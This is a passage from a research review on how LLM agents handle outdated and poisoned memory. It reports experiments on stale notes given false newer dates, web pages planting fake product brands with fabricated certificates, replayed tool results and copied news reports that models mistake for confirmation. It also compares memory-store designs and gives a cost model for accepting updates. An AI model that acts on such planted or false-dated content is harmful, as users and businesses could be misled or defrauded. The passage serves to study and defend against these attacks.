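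Half the scenarios form the Benefit suite, in which the model can't do the task without a stored note. A user might ask for a flight on "my usual airline", and only the note names the airline. When the note was out of date, the models followed it 92% to 100% of the time. Nothing in the prompt contradicted the note, and the model had to pick one of the three options, so this is hardly a mistake in reasoning. When the memory contained both the old and the current value, the two smaller models picked the old one half the time, and the two larger ones almost never did.

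The other half, the Safety suite, also gives the model the current value, in a dated entry representing a tool's output. For example, the calendar lists a meeting in Room B, while a stored note lists it in Room A. Without any note, the models were right at least 98% of the time, so a large drop in accuracy must come from the note. The 0.6B model followed a plain stale note in 19% of cases, and the 8B model never did.

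Hu and Ramachandran then made the note more convincing in three steps, partly by making it look more recent. The 8B model followed it 2% of the time at the first step, 94% at the second and 100% at the third. For the 0.6B model, the figures were 48%, 43% and 63%. The 8B model had handled the plain note best, but it was the easiest to mislead at the strongest level.

A four-factor design separated the effects of the cues. The stale note either had a heading that marked it as a note or had no heading. Its date was older or newer than that of the current entry, its source was plain or official-sounding, and it came last or first in the prompt. Combining these options gives 16 versions of each scenario. The effect of a feature is the average share of cases in which the model followed the note across the eight versions with it, minus the average across the eight without it.

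| Change to the stale note | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No heading | +0.23 | +0.39 | +0.30 | +0.32 |
| Newer date | +0.26 | +0.15 | +0.52 | +0.56 |
| Official-sounding source | +0.13 | +0.11 | +0.12 | +0.14 |
| First in the prompt | +0.22 | −0.01 | −0.14 | −0.11 |

For the 8B model, a newer date raised the share by 56 percentage points, more than any other change. The effect was smallest for the 1.7B model, so it does not grow steadily with size. An official-sounding source made little difference for any model.

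The share jumped once the note was dated one day later than the current entry, and it levelled off at larger gaps. A separate test showed that the larger models read the dates correctly. Preferring the newer item is a sensible rule, but the note's date was false, and an attacker could exploit the same rule by replaying an old tool result with a new timestamp. Restoring the heading removed the jump, which suggests that the date misleads a model mainly when nothing marks the item as a stored note.

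Two remedies worked. Labelling every item with its source and date raised the accuracy of the 8B model from 41% to 95% and that of the 0.6B model from 49% to 79%. Such labels protect an agent only if the attacker can't write them. Removing the outdated item from the prompt raised accuracy to 95% for the 0.6B model and to 100% for the other models. But the experimenters knew which item was outdated. In a working agent, some other component has to identify it, and that component might discard a current item or keep an outdated one.

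Hu and Ramachandran also tried a written rule telling the models to prefer the newest authoritative source. The rule had little effect and sometimes made the models follow the stale note more often.

The study is limited to small models, and most of the results come from one family. Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters also followed notes with newer dates (+0.53 and +0.41), but a 1-billion-parameter model hardly did (+0.06). The prompts were fixed, so no model could call the calendar again or ask the user. Letting the models reason before answering did not help, but that test used the Benefit suite, where the prompt contains nothing they could have used to identify the stale note.

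The note in the Safety suite is always wrong, just as one side of the conflict is always right in the earlier tests. A model that ignored every note would therefore get a perfect score, but it would also ignore a correct note saying that the user moved the meeting to Room A an hour ago.

### Dates and the newest models

A test from October 2026 includes much stronger models. Oh, Jwa and colleagues (2026), in *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA*, gave models an older and a newer version of a Wikipedia page, each with its true revision date. The question was about a day when the newer version was already current. Each version also had a collection date, the day someone fetched it, which doesn't show when the text changed. The experimenters swapped the two collection dates, so the older version's collection date matched the day in the question.

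This swap lowered the accuracy of five open-weight models by 37.6 to 51.4 percentage points. Qwen2.5 72B fell from 77.1% to 28.3%. On a separate set of 128 pages, the loss was about as large when the prompt told the models not to choose by collection date. On the same pages, the accuracy of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 fell by at most 2.3 points, within the margin of error.

The newest models can thus ignore an irrelevant date when the right one appears next to it. This is easier than spotting a false update, where the revision date may be false or the text may describe a change that never happened. The swap also tests whether a model favors a date that matches the question, which is different from favoring the newest item.

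### Does more searching help?

An agent with a search tool can look for a second source, unlike a model with a fixed prompt, but it may also open more planted pages. In March 2026, a televised consumer investigation in China invented a fitness tracker called Apollo-9 and spread fabricated reviews and rankings of it on the web. Several chatbots then listed it among their top recommendations. No older fact contradicted these pages, and a model can't count never having heard of a product as evidence that it is fake, because the product may have come out after the model's training ended.

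Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a controlled version of this situation in *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*. They took 72,039 real web pages and added 770 fake ones promoting 154 invented brands of products such as sunscreen and power banks. The fake pages present the same false claims at three levels. Level 1 pages only assert the claim, level 2 pages place it inside a plausible guide or ranking, and level 3 pages add ratings, certificates and test reports that seem to confirm one another.

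Ten models answered 120 questions at each level. Searches returned only titles, addresses and dates, and the agent then chose which pages to open, in at most ten rounds. The table shows how often five of the models recommended a fake brand, as a percentage of the runs in which they encountered it. The cautious prompt warned the agent about unfamiliar brands and told it to check important claims against independent sources.

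| Model | Standard prompt: level 1 / 2 / 3 | Cautious prompt: level 1 / 2 / 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 30 / 39 / 52 | 17 / 20 / 33 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 33 / 48 / 47 | 33 / 49 / 43 |
| Kimi K3 | 38 / 32 / 36 | 11 / 24 / 19 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 27 / 45 / 32 | 25 / 25 / 23 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 59 / 64 / 65 | 55 / 52 / 47 |

The warning helped Kimi K3 a lot but barely helped GPT-5.6-sol. Across the ten models, it added an average of 1.8 tool calls per question and increased token use by about a quarter. A GPT-5.5 judge also rated the answers slightly less useful. Letting the models reason before answering helped both models tested that way. Under the cautious prompt, it reduced Qwen3.8 27B's average rate across the three levels from 43.3% to 23.5%.

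Bi and colleagues tested whether searching itself protects an agent by also giving Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8 27B a simpler set-up, in which the system ran one search, put the full text of the top pages in the prompt and required an answer. With either prompt, both models recommended fake brands less often when they could search repeatedly. This was still true when counting only the questions on which the model had met a fake brand in both set-ups, so the agents' advantage was not just luck in avoiding the planted pages. For these two models, the benefit of searching outweighed the extra exposure.

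The judge also scored whether each agent had recognised the planted evidence as unverifiable or only apparently independent. Repeated searching made little difference to this score, and many of the changes were too small to tell from chance. The agent leaves the fake brand out of its answer without working out what is wrong with the pages that promote it, which Bi and colleagues call "resistance without recognition". This could happen, for example, if further searching turns up better-documented brands that push the fake one off the list.

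Agents rarely made deliberate checks. Bi and colleagues counted a check only if the agent searched for independent evidence about the fake brand and then opened a new page that the attacker had not planted. This happened in about 2% of runs with the standard prompt and 17% with the cautious one. With the cautious prompt, the rate of checking stayed the same as the planted evidence looked better from level 1 to level 3, but the share of runs ending in a recommendation rose from 28.6% to 38.6%. Most runs in which an agent first accepted a fake brand and then checked it ended without a recommendation, but only 23 such runs used the cautious prompt, too few to compare the levels.

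As with silent recovery from a wrong tool result, an agent that resists without recognising may still store a claim from the planted page.

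## Retiring superseded facts: detection, overwriting and invalidation

Suppose for now that every source is honest. The purchasing assistant stored "supplier: A" in March, and in June it reads an accurate notice that the company has switched to supplier B. It has to recognise that the notice replaces the March note and then keep the old note from influencing later orders.

A developer can arrange this in four ways. The store can keep every note and list the newest relevant ones first in search results. It can keep every note but lower the scores of older ones, so that an old note still comes first if it matches the question much better. It can overwrite the old note. Or it can keep the old note, mark it as no longer valid and leave it out of ordinary searches. Overwriting and invalidating both require the system to detect, when the notice arrives, that it concerns the same fact as the old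 note. Ranking by date and weighting by recency take less work because they need only a date on each note.

*FadeMem* (2026) combines recency weighting with a check for contradictions. When a language model judges that a new memory contradicts an older one, the system multiplies the older one's strength by

exp(−ρ · min(Δ/*W*, 1)),

where Δ is the time between the two memories, *W* is a window in days and ρ sets the size of the effect. If ρ is 1 and the window is 30 days, a month-old note keeps 37% of its strength, but a note from yesterday keeps 97%. A supplier that the company dropped after one day would stay almost as prominent as before.

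### The cost of one leftover note

Retiring superseded facts would be unnecessary if models reliably picked the newer of two notes. Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, using a task from MemoryAgentBench, a test of agent memory. The task uses numbered statements, and a higher-numbered statement replaces a lower-numbered one about the same fact. For each of 74 questions, they built two prompts of four statements. The first had the current statement and three unrelated ones, and the second swapped one unrelated statement for the obsolete one.

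That single replacement lowered accuracy from 100% to 44.6% for Qwen2.5 7B and from 100% to 87.8% for Qwen3 14B. In all 50 new errors, the model gave the obsolete value, although the prompt explained the numbering. But the facts are invented, and the updates often contradict real ones. For example, one update replaces Pierre Beaumarchais, the real author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, with Thomas Kyd. The models may have relied on facts learned in training, so the effect could be smaller for a private fact such as a company's supplier.

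### Why similarity does not reveal a contradiction

Text similarity, which memory stores already compute, is a poor signal for detecting updates. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (Yadav, 2026) measured cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, on 98 labelled pairs of statements. Repeats of a fact averaged 0.800 similarity to the original, and contradictions averaged 0.812. Contradictions score so high because they can differ from the original by a single number, as in "the service runs on port 8000" and "the service runs on port 8080", while a paraphrase can change most of the words.

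Yadav reports an AUC of 0.59, close to chance. In the abstract, this figure is for telling a contradicted fact from a repeated one, but in the results section it is for telling repeats from all other pairs. No threshold worked well. The best, 0.98, would have classed 15 pairs as repeats, only 10 of them correctly, and missed another 22 repeats.

Similarity can still narrow the search. *MEMOIR* (2026) selects pairs with a similarity score of at least 0.85, runs a detector for negation and contradiction, and then asks a language model to judge each pair under three framings. Many of Yadav's contradictions scored below 0.85, so this cut-off could exclude real updates from the later checks, although scores from different embedding models may not be comparable. MEMOIR's method has not yet been tested at large scale.

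### A supersession rule with two kinds of time

Yadav's own system, MemStrata, compares facts by their structure. A language model turns each statement into a subject, a relation and an object. The object is the value that could change, and the subject must not contain it. For example, "The company buys its bearings from A" might become the subject "the company's bearing supplier", the relation "is" and the object "A". The subject and relation together form the key.

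When a new statement arrives, MemStrata looks for an active entry with the same key. If there is none, it stores the statement as a new fact. If the entry has the same object, the statement is a repeat. If the object differs, MemStrata closes the old entry and links it to the new one. This comparison does not use similarity, but a statement that does not fit the three-part form goes to a fallback that relies on similarity and a language model.

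Closing an entry instead of deleting it keeps the history. Databases have long recorded two times to do this: valid time, when a fact was true in the world, and system time, when the database held it as its current record. *TOKI* (2026) applies both to agent memory. Suppose the company started buying from supplier A on 1 January and switched to supplier B on 1 June, but the assistant learned of the switch on 20 June. The ledger would contain three entries.

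| Entry | True in the world | Held by the ledger |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier is A | From 1 January, no end known | 1 January to 20 June |
| The supplier is A | 1 January to 1 June | From 20 June |
| The supplier is B | From 1 June | From 20 June |

A query to such a ledger gives one date for each kind of time. To find out who supplied the company on 10 June according to the ledger of 15 June, you look for the entry whose two periods contain those dates, which names A. According to the ledger of 30 June, the supplier on that date was B. The company can therefore see that an order to A on 10 June was a mistake and why the assistant made it. MemStrata also stores start and end dates, but Yadav tested only questions about current values and used the order of arrival in place of real dates.

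The tests used 90 pairs of statements about software, identical except for the changed value. With a 7-billion-parameter model, ordinary RAG answered 20% to 43% of questions correctly across four sets, and MemStrata answered 95% to 100%. Much of the difference came from RAG declining to answer. When the model had to answer, RAG was right 63% to 85% of the time and gave the outdated value 15% to 40% of the time. MemStrata gave the outdated value at most 3% of the time. Its advantage comes from supersession, since switching off that feature alone reduced its average accuracy from 99% to 33%. However, RAG had no dates to use, so these results don't show that supersession beats retrieval with dated statements.

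The rule works only if the model produces the same key for both versions of a fact. It did so for about 97% of the pairs about code but only 44% of the pairs in free prose. On the prose, MemStrata scored 62%, while RAG with a reranking model scored 74%. Yadav considered that test flawed and left it out of the main results, but notes written by people look more like the prose than like the templates. *What Should an Agent Forget?* (2026) also groups facts by a label, or slot, and ignores only spaces and capitalization when comparing labels, so it would match "Supplier" with "supplier" but not with "vendor".

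### A test on facts that really changed

In *StaleBench*, Murshed (2026) tested all four approaches on 892 facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as an athlete's team or the holder of an office. The facts and their dates come from Wikidata, a public database, so none of the tested systems helped decide which value is current. Murshed used 424 facts to tune the methods and 468 to test them. Each memory store received the statements in chronological order and then had to find the current value for questions such as "Which team does Peter Sagan currently play for?"

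The table gives the percentage of test questions for which the first search result was the current or an outdated version of the fact. The contamination column gives the percentage for which the first five results included both.

| Method | Current version first | Outdated version first | Contamination | Statements stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all, rank by similarity | 46.4 | 53.0 | 97.4 | 995 |
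| Keep all, re-rank by date | 92.5 | 4.9 | 97.4 | 995 |
| Keep all, weight by recency | 78.4 | 20.3 | 93.6 | 995 |
| Overwrite if similar enough | 85.9 | 7.3 | 13.7 | 513 |
| Overwrite if the name matches exactly | 97.2 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 467 |
| Overwrite, with the true matches supplied | 97.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 468 |

Similarity search picks the correct version no more often than chance, because both versions name the athlete in the question. Re-ranking takes the two most similar statements and puts the newer one first. This nearly doubles the share of correct first results but leaves contamination unchanged, because it only reorders what the search found.

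Re-ranking also works best on facts that rarely change. It was right for 96.7% of facts with two versions but only 53.3% of the 45 facts with three or more, because the current version was often missing from the two statements it compared. Comparing more statements could include the current version, but would also bring in newer statements about other people.

Exact name matching looks almost perfect here partly because the test's 468 facts concern 467 different subjects, so recognising the name nearly always identifies the fact. A purchasing agent might store a supplier's address, prices and delivery times. If it matched only the name, it would overwrite the address with a new price.

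### The same first result and very different answers

Murshed then gave each method's first five results to a language model and checked its answers. Two of the methods are especially easy to compare because both identify the person named in the question, gather the stored statements about that person and put the newest first. One keeps every version, and the other overwrites old versions as new ones arrive. They returned the same first statement for all 468 questions, and that statement was current 98.9% of the time.

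Qwen2.5 14B answered 98.3% of the questions correctly with overwriting and 32.7% with every version kept. For GLM-4.6, the figures were 97.9% and 68.4%. The two methods would score equally on a measure based only on the first result. Keeping every version would score higher on a measure of whether the current version appears anywhere in the first five results.

The difference arises because the model reads all five statements. In prompts Murshed built to isolate the effect, Qwen was right 99.1% of the time when the prompt held only the current statement, 85.0% when an outdated statement came before it, and 31.4% when the outdated statement came after it. It mostly answered with whatever came last. Search results usually start with the best match, which puts the current statement in the worst position for this model. Re-ranking by date therefore reduced Qwen's accuracy from 55.8% to 32.9%,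 and presenting the same results in reverse order raised it to 70.3%. GLM-4.6 lost a similar amount in either order, so here too the best order depends on the model. When the store held one version of each fact, reversing the results didn't change any answers.

Showing the year of every statement in the prompt recovered most of the accuracy lost by keeping old versions. Qwen's accuracy with all versions kept rose from 32.7% to 98.3%, the same as with overwriting. GLM-4.6 reached 95.7%, compared with 97.2% for overwriting. If the dates are correct, a developer can leave old versions in the prompt with little loss of accuracy.

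That conclusion may not hold for every fact. The prompts in the test by Poikarayil and colleagues also showed which statement was newer, but the models still chose the older one. The tests differ in how often the models already had an answer that could compete with the update. Qwen had few such answers on StaleBench, where it could answer only 8.8% of the questions without being given any statements. The way a prompt presents the history may matter too. In *Ground Truth First*, Spencer (2026) found that an assistant answered 79 of 81 questions correctly when its memory described past values in ordinary prose, and 72 when the memory listed superseded entries separately with their dates.

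Another way to keep every version is to choose the current value in two steps. In *Reliable Post-Retrieval Assembly for Agent Memory* (2026), a language model first lists the candidate values in the retrieved statements, and a separate step picks the newest. On the longest MemoryAgentBench history, this method reached 82% with GPT-4o mini and 93% with GPT-4o, and it beat a one-step pipeline by 21 points on the same evidence. Changing only the component that picks the newest value made no difference at that length, so the gain seems to come from listing the candidates. The gain appeared only where statements carried an explicit version number.

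### Recognising a fact under a shorter name

People rarely repeat a full name, so after a first mention of Marcelo Ebrard, a Mexican politician, later notes may say only "Ebrard". Murshed repeated the test, shortening names wherever possible in every statement after the first mention. The table shows how often the current version came first, in percent.

| Method | Full names | Short names |
|---|---|---|
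| Overwrite if the name matches exactly | 97.2 | 16.9 |
| Overwrite if similar enough | 85.9 | 51.3 |
| Overwrite if the name matches approximately | 96.8 | 71.4 |
| Overwrite using a table of short names | 97.2 | 77.6 |
| Approximate matching, also applied to the question | 98.9 | 83.1 |
| Table of short names, also applied to the question | 99.4 | 91.2 |
| Overwrite, with the true matches supplied | 97.9 | 82.7 |

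Exact matching fails because it treats "Ebrard" as a different person from "Marcelo Ebrard". The old statement with the full name then stays in the store, where it is the best match for a question that uses the full name. Approximate matching can connect the two names because it compares the three-letter sequences they share.

Even the method given the true name matches fell to 82.7%. It retired every old version correctly, but the remaining statement used the name "Ebrard", and a similarity search for "Marcelo Ebrard" sometimes returned a statement about somebody else. Running the same name matching on the question avoids this by letting the system go straight to the matching entry. This requires no extra data and added about 12 points with approximate matching and 14 with the table.

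These figures are close to a best case. The list of names contained only the subjects of the 468 facts. When Murshed extended it to 2,995 names, approximate matching on both sides fell from about level with the true-match method to 19.7 points below it. A table can connect the nickname "VR46" with the motorcycle racer Valentino Rossi, but comparing letters can't. Every question also used a full name, whereas a user might ask "who does he ride for now?"

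Asking a language model to match the facts did not solve the problem. Murshed showed GLM-4.6 each new statement with the four most similar stored ones and asked which, if any, described the same fact. The current version then came first for 84.6% of questions with full names and 45.9% with short names. The right statement was usually among the four, but the model often answered that none matched. Unlike the approximate matcher, the model had no list of names, and Murshed tried only one prompt, so better results are probably possible.

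### Overwriting or marking as invalid

Same-fact detection can also mistake different facts for the same one. With the similarity threshold, 73 of the 995 statements overwrote a different fact, and 26 facts disappeared from the store completely. The store keeps no record of facts lost this way.

Invalidation makes the error reversible, because anyone who notices it can restore the retired statement. When detection was good, invalidation was as accurate as overwriting. With the table of short names, both methods scored 97.2% with full names and 77.6% with short ones. Invalidation took more space, with 995 stored statements instead of 467 or 469. With the less reliable similarity threshold, it did slightly worse than overwriting (82.1% against 85.9%), because a wrongly retired statement ranked below the one that had replaced it. A purchasing assistant also has to answer questions about past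 orders, so invalidation is the better choice unless storage is very limited or the law requires deletion.

Both methods go wrong when a fact has several values at once, as when the company buys from both A and B. Murshed tested this on a larger set of 2,904 facts, most of which can have several values. For those, overwriting with the true matches supplied left 87.1% of the valid values in the first five results, while keeping everything and weighting by recency left 93.7%. An agent therefore needs to know which attributes allow only one value before it retires anything.

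### What deployed memory systems do

Murshed also ran three memory systems that developers can install and one research method on 150 of the facts. Mem0 is an open-source memory library, Graphiti is the engine behind the memory service Zep, and LangMem comes from the software company LangChain. The research method, ERASE, comes from *Language Modeling with Editable External Knowledge* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024). When a document arrives, ERASE deletes or rewrites older entries that the document affects. In tests with two models that are now old, Li and colleagues found that ERASE raised accuracy by 6 to 13 percentage points over ordinary RAG.

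In the next table, Qwen2.5 14B both managed the memory and answered the questions. All figures are percentages.

| System | Contamination | Correct answers, full names | Correct answers, short names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all, rank by similarity | 97.3 | 57.3 | 42.7 |
| Mem0 2.0.11 | 94.7 | 62.7 | 58.0 |
| Mem0 0.1.118 | 59.3 | 72.0 | 50.0 |
| Graphiti, default search | 94.7 | 59.3 | 43.3 |
| Graphiti, valid entries first | 12.0 | 89.3 | 77.3 |
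| LangMem | 17.3 | 83.3 | 60.0 |
| ERASE | 10.0 | 86.7 | 80.7 |
| Approximate name matching on statements and questions | 0.7 | 100.0 | 92.0 |

In the older Mem0 release, a model compares each new memory with similar stored ones and can add, update or delete memories. On these facts it made 149 updates and 31 deletions. The newer release only adds memories by default, and it turned 329 statements into 857 memories. The older release's updates sometimes gave a memory the new statement's label but left the old text in place. Judging by labels, the current value came first for 91.3% of questions, but judging by the text, it came first for only 57.3%.

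Graphiti detected most changes, invalidating 157 entries for 179 changes, but its default search returned invalid entries along with valid ones. Putting valid entries first raised correct answers from 59.3% to 89.3%. The library has a filter for this, but developers have to switch it on. Defaults like these may help explain the low scores Spencer cites from MemoryAgentBench's update task, 18% for Mem0 and 7% for Graphiti.

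Changing the model affected some systems more than others. With GLM-4.6, LangMem merged statements into short biographies, one of which listed a racer's teams year by year, and correct answers fell from 83.3% to 61.3%. About a quarter of the top memories included a year after 2020, although none of the statements went past 2020. The model had added facts from its training, and nothing in the store distinguished them from the facts it had been given. The default prompt in Mem0's older release is for extracting facts about the user. GLM-4.6 followed it literally and extracted nothing from 307 of the 329 statements, which were all about other people.

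ERASE did better with GLM-4.6 than with Qwen, reaching 98.0% with full names. With Qwen, it deleted facts that the new statement didn't concern, and for 13.3% of the facts, no version appeared in the search results. With GLM-4.6, the larger model, that share fell to 1.3%. ERASE can edit only the five stored entries that its search returns, so short names limited it with both models.

This is the narrowest evidence in Murshed's study, since it covers only 150 facts and one answering model, and new releases may behave differently. A developer can run the most basic check by hand. Murshed told Mem0 first that the cyclist Peter Sagan rides for Bora-Hansgrohe and then that he rides for TotalEnergies, and asked for his current team. The older release kept only the current memory, while the newer release kept both and returned the outdated one first.

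### When nobody states the new value

All of these methods depend on a statement that gives the new value. But an agent may see only a failure, such as when a tool stops working on a certain kind of file. *TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) simulated this with tasks in which the correct tool changed without notice.

TEPA stores a key (the kind of task), a value (the tool that worked), and the numbers of later outcomes that supported it (*s*) or contradicted it (*f*). It estimates the chance that the stored value still holds as

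*q* = (*s* + 1) / (*s* + *f* + 2)

and moves the item to an archive if *q* falls below 0.3 after at least five outcomes. This test alone would react slowly, since an item with 40 successes would need 95 failures to fall below 0.3. TEPA therefore also archives an item when fewer than 34% of its recent outcomes were successes, provided there have been at least three. Later evidence can make an archived value active again.

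In the phase where the correct tool had changed, TEPA succeeded in 95.0% of tasks. An agent that kept every item active succeeded in only 21.0%, which was worse than the 30.9% for an agent with no memory. Zhou and colleagues explain that if an agent retrieves an outdated item with probability ξ and then follows it with probability η, the item adds at least ξη to the error rate. With ξ = 0.8 and η = 0.5, that is 40 percentage points. Memory does harm overall when ξη exceeds the benefit of the items that are still correct.

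Last-write-wins also scored 21.0%, because in this simulation it stored only successes. After the tool changed, the agent kept trying the old one, failed, and had no new success to store. In a MemoryAgentBench test where statements gave the new value directly, last-write-wins and TEPA both reached 89.0%. Counting outcomes is therefore worthwhile mainly when an agent has to infer a change from its own failures.

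The simulation used no language model and supplied the correct key for every task. When 20% of the keys were wrong, TEPA's success rate fell from 95.0% to 77.7%. In a further test on changing user preferences, a version that checked new items before using them did about as well overall as an assistant with no memory. On questions that combine several facts, TEPA answered only 4% correctly, compared with 8% when the store kept everything.

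### If the dates or the order are wrong

In StaleBench, statements arrive in the order in which they became true, and their dates are correct. Murshed tested the effect of shuffling the dates, the order of arrival, or both. The table shows how often the current version came first, in percent.

| Method | Both correct | Dates shuffled | Arrival shuffled | Both shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all, rank by similarity | 46.4 | 46.4 | 46.4 | 46.4 |
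| Keep all, re-rank by date | 92.5 | 48.4 | 92.5 | 44.9 |
| Overwrite with each new arrival | 97.2 | 97.2 | 47.2 | 47.2 |
| Overwrite only if the date is newer | 97.2 | 48.8 | 97.2 | 45.0 |

Each method relies on one of the two signals and falls to the level of plain similarity search when that signal is wrong. Marking old entries as invalid does not prevent this drop, since the score also falls to 47.2% when the agent invalidates entries by order of arrival.

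Late reports are more common than completely shuffled records. For example, an assistant that already knows about the move to B may open a forwarded email from last year that names A. Murshed simulated this by delivering the last two versions of some facts in the wrong order, with correct dates. When this affected 10% of the facts, the score for overwriting with each new arrival dropped from 97.2% to 87.5%, and at 25% it dropped to 72.9%. Contamination stayed at zero throughout because the store held only one version of each affected fact, so a check for conflicting versions would not have found that the stored version was outdated.

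Overwriting only when the date is newer stayed at 97.2% in this test. It is the better default where a trustworthy system, such as an order database, writes the dates. On web pages, the author chooses the date, so under this rule a single false date could retire a correct fact.

The date and the order of arrival can also disagree, which gives the agent grounds to doubt one of them. Most memory systems can't record that doubt. According to *MoM* (2026), Graphiti settles conflicts by timestamp and can't represent one as unresolved. MoM's own design can store a conflict as unresolved and can reverse an earlier decision. An unresolved conflict would give the purchasing assistant a reason to check the contract before sending the next order.

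## Telling a genuine update from a false one

Retiring an old fact makes sense only if the statement replacing it is true. When the purchasing assistant opens a page of unknown quality that names B, it has to decide whether to believe the page before it retires its note about A.

### What belief revision theory assumes

Logicians and computer scientists have studied how to add a contradicting statement to a set of beliefs since the 1980s. Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson (1985) set out the dominant theory in *On the logic of theory change*, and it goes by their initials, AGM. It represents an agent's beliefs as a set *K* of sentences that includes everything that follows from them. To revise *K* by a new sentence *p*, the agent gives up just enough to stop believing that *p* is false, and then adds *p*:

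*K* ∗ *p* = (*K* ÷ ¬*p*) + *p*.

Suppose the assistant believes that the company has only one supplier and that the supplier is A. To accept that B is a supplier, it must give up one of these two beliefs. Much of the theory concerns which one to give up, and one answer is the belief that is less useful for further reasoning.

Under AGM's Success rule, *p* always belongs to the revised belief set *K* ∗ *p*, so the agent cannot reject *p* and ends up believing whatever it was told last. For the supplier, this is last-write-wins. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) describes Success as the most controversial of the six basic rules for revision, because an agent may reasonably find some statements too implausible to accept.

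AGM also assumes that the world doesn't change while the agent learns about it. Katsuno and Mendelzon (1992) argued in *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* that updating a database after the world has changed is a different operation from revising it and needs different rules. This distinction separates a note that has gone out of date from one that was always wrong, but it only helps once the assistant believes the page.

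Theories of non-prioritised revision drop the Success rule. In *Credibility Limited Revision* (Hansson, Fermé and colleagues, 2001), the agent revises its beliefs by *p* if *p* is in a set *C* of credible sentences, and otherwise leaves them unchanged. Another version, selective revision, lets the agent accept part of a message. If a page reports that the company has switched to B and that payments should go to a new bank account, the assistant could accept the new supplier but not the new account.

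Deciding what belongs in *C* is the difficult part. One definition from Hansson and colleagues excludes anything that contradicts a fixed set of core beliefs. That would work for a fact that can't change, such as the host of the first World Cup, but if the note about a supplier were a core belief, the agent could never revise it. For facts that can change, the agent needs to estimate how likely the report is to be true.

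### The odds that a report is genuine

Suppose there is a 1% chance that the company has changed suppliers since the assistant last confirmed its note. If the supplier has changed, the page shows the change 90% of the time. If it hasn't, the page falsely shows a change 0.5% of the time.

Out of 10,000 such notes, 100 are out of date, and the assistant finds a report of the change for 90 of them. The other 9,900 notes are still correct, but false reports contradict about 50 of them. Of the roughly 140 reports that contradict a note, 90 (65%) are therefore genuine. If false reports contradicted 5% of the correct notes, there would be 495 false reports, and only 15% of the contradicting reports would be genuine.

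In general, if *h* is the chance that the fact has changed, *d* the chance that a page reports a real change and *f* the chance that it reports a false one, the odds that the report is genuine are

*h* / (1 − *h*) × *d* / *f*.

The value of *h* depends on the hazard rate and on how long ago the assistant last confirmed the note. The table uses a hazard rate of 0.2 a year and keeps *d* at 90%. The last three columns give the chance that a contradicting report is genuine.

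| Time since last confirmation | Chance of a change | *f* = 0.5% | *f* = 5% | *f* = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 days | 1% | 65% | 15% | 2% |
| 6 months | 10% | 95% | 65% | 16% |
| 1 year | 18% | 98% | 80% | 28% |
| 3 years | 45% | 99% | 94% | 60% |

An agent may have good reason to believe a page that contradicts a three-year-old note, but to be suspicious of the same page if the note is from this month. The agent can only tell these cases apart if it stores dates with its notes.

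The 50% column represents a fact that an attacker is targeting. Attackers concentrate on facts worth money, such as where to send a payment, so a rate averaged over all facts will be much too low for those. A developer should estimate *f* separately for each kind of fact and each channel.

Both rates are measurable for honest sources. In *Truth Discovery and Copying Detection in a Dynamic World*, Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009) collected weekly restaurant listings for Manhattan from 12 websites. Of the 5,269 restaurants that at least two sites mentioned, 280 had recently closed, and Google Maps still listed 228 of those. They measured each site's coverage, the share of real changes it picked up, and its exactness, which falls each time it records a wrong value. Coverage corresponds roughly to *d* and exactness to 1 − *f*.

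TimeOut had a coverage of 0.42 and an exactness of 0.996, so a change reported there multiplies the odds that the change is real by about 105. With a 1% prior chance of a change, the report is about as likely to be true as false. DiningGuide scored 0.10 and 0.90, which gives a factor of 1, so its reports are no evidence of a change. Low coverage also makes the absence of a report weak evidence that nothing has changed, because a site that picks up only a tenth of changes will usually still show the old value after a real one.

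These are rates of honest mistakes. An attacker can run an accurate site for a year and then post one false update, and no one could predict it from the site's record.

### What each error costs

A 65% chance of being right may still be too low to act on. Let *P* be the chance that the report is genuine, *c*<sub>F</sub> the cost of accepting a false update and *c*<sub>M</sub> the cost of missing a genuine one. Accepting the report costs (1 − *P*) × *c*<sub>F</sub> on average, and keeping the old note costs *P* × *c*<sub>M</sub>. Accepting is therefore cheaper when

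*P* > *c*<sub>F</sub> / (*c*<sub>F</sub> + *c*<sub>M</sub>).

Suppose an order sent to the old supplier causes a delay that costs $200, and an order sent to a fraudster loses a $5,000 prepayment. The threshold for accepting the report is then 96%. At *P* = 65%, accepting the report costs about $1,770 on average and keeping the note costs about $130, so the assistant should keep A even though the page is probably right. Getting fresh confirmation would be better still if it costs less than $130.

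If the assistant is drafting a list of suppliers for a colleague to review, the two errors might be about equally harmful, and 65% is enough to put B on the list. An agent can therefore have good reason to use B for one task and A for another on the same day, but it can't do that if its memory store has overwritten one of them.

When the stakes are this unequal, even a low rate of false reports can make a single report too risky to accept. With these stakes and a 1% chance that a fact has changed, the assistant should accept a single report only if fewer than about 1 in 2,750 unchanged facts are falsely reported as changed, and few open websites are likely to meet that standard.

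### Why copies do not count as confirmation

A second report can strengthen the evidence for a change if it is independent of the first. With false reports at 5%, one page naming B gives a 15% chance that the change is real. If a second page independently names B, it multiplies the odds by 18 again and raises the chance to 77%. But if the second page copied the first, it would name B whether or not the company had switched, so its factor is 1 and the chance stays at 15%.

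News outlets often run copies of the same article. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) found that 18.9% of 200,000 English news articles had a near-copy at another outlet. Most of these were agency stories, syndicated pieces, or articles shared among papers with the same owner. The true share is higher because many articles' near-copies were not in the sample.

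They then showed four models false claims about invented people, so that the models had no prior knowledge to rely on. The table gives the percentage of 80 such claims that each model accepted as true.

| Model | One report | Three copies from different outlets | Three copies, labelled as one source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6 | 71 | 74 |
| phi4 14B | 21 | 90 | 82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93 | 100 | 79 |
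| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64 | 76 | 0 |

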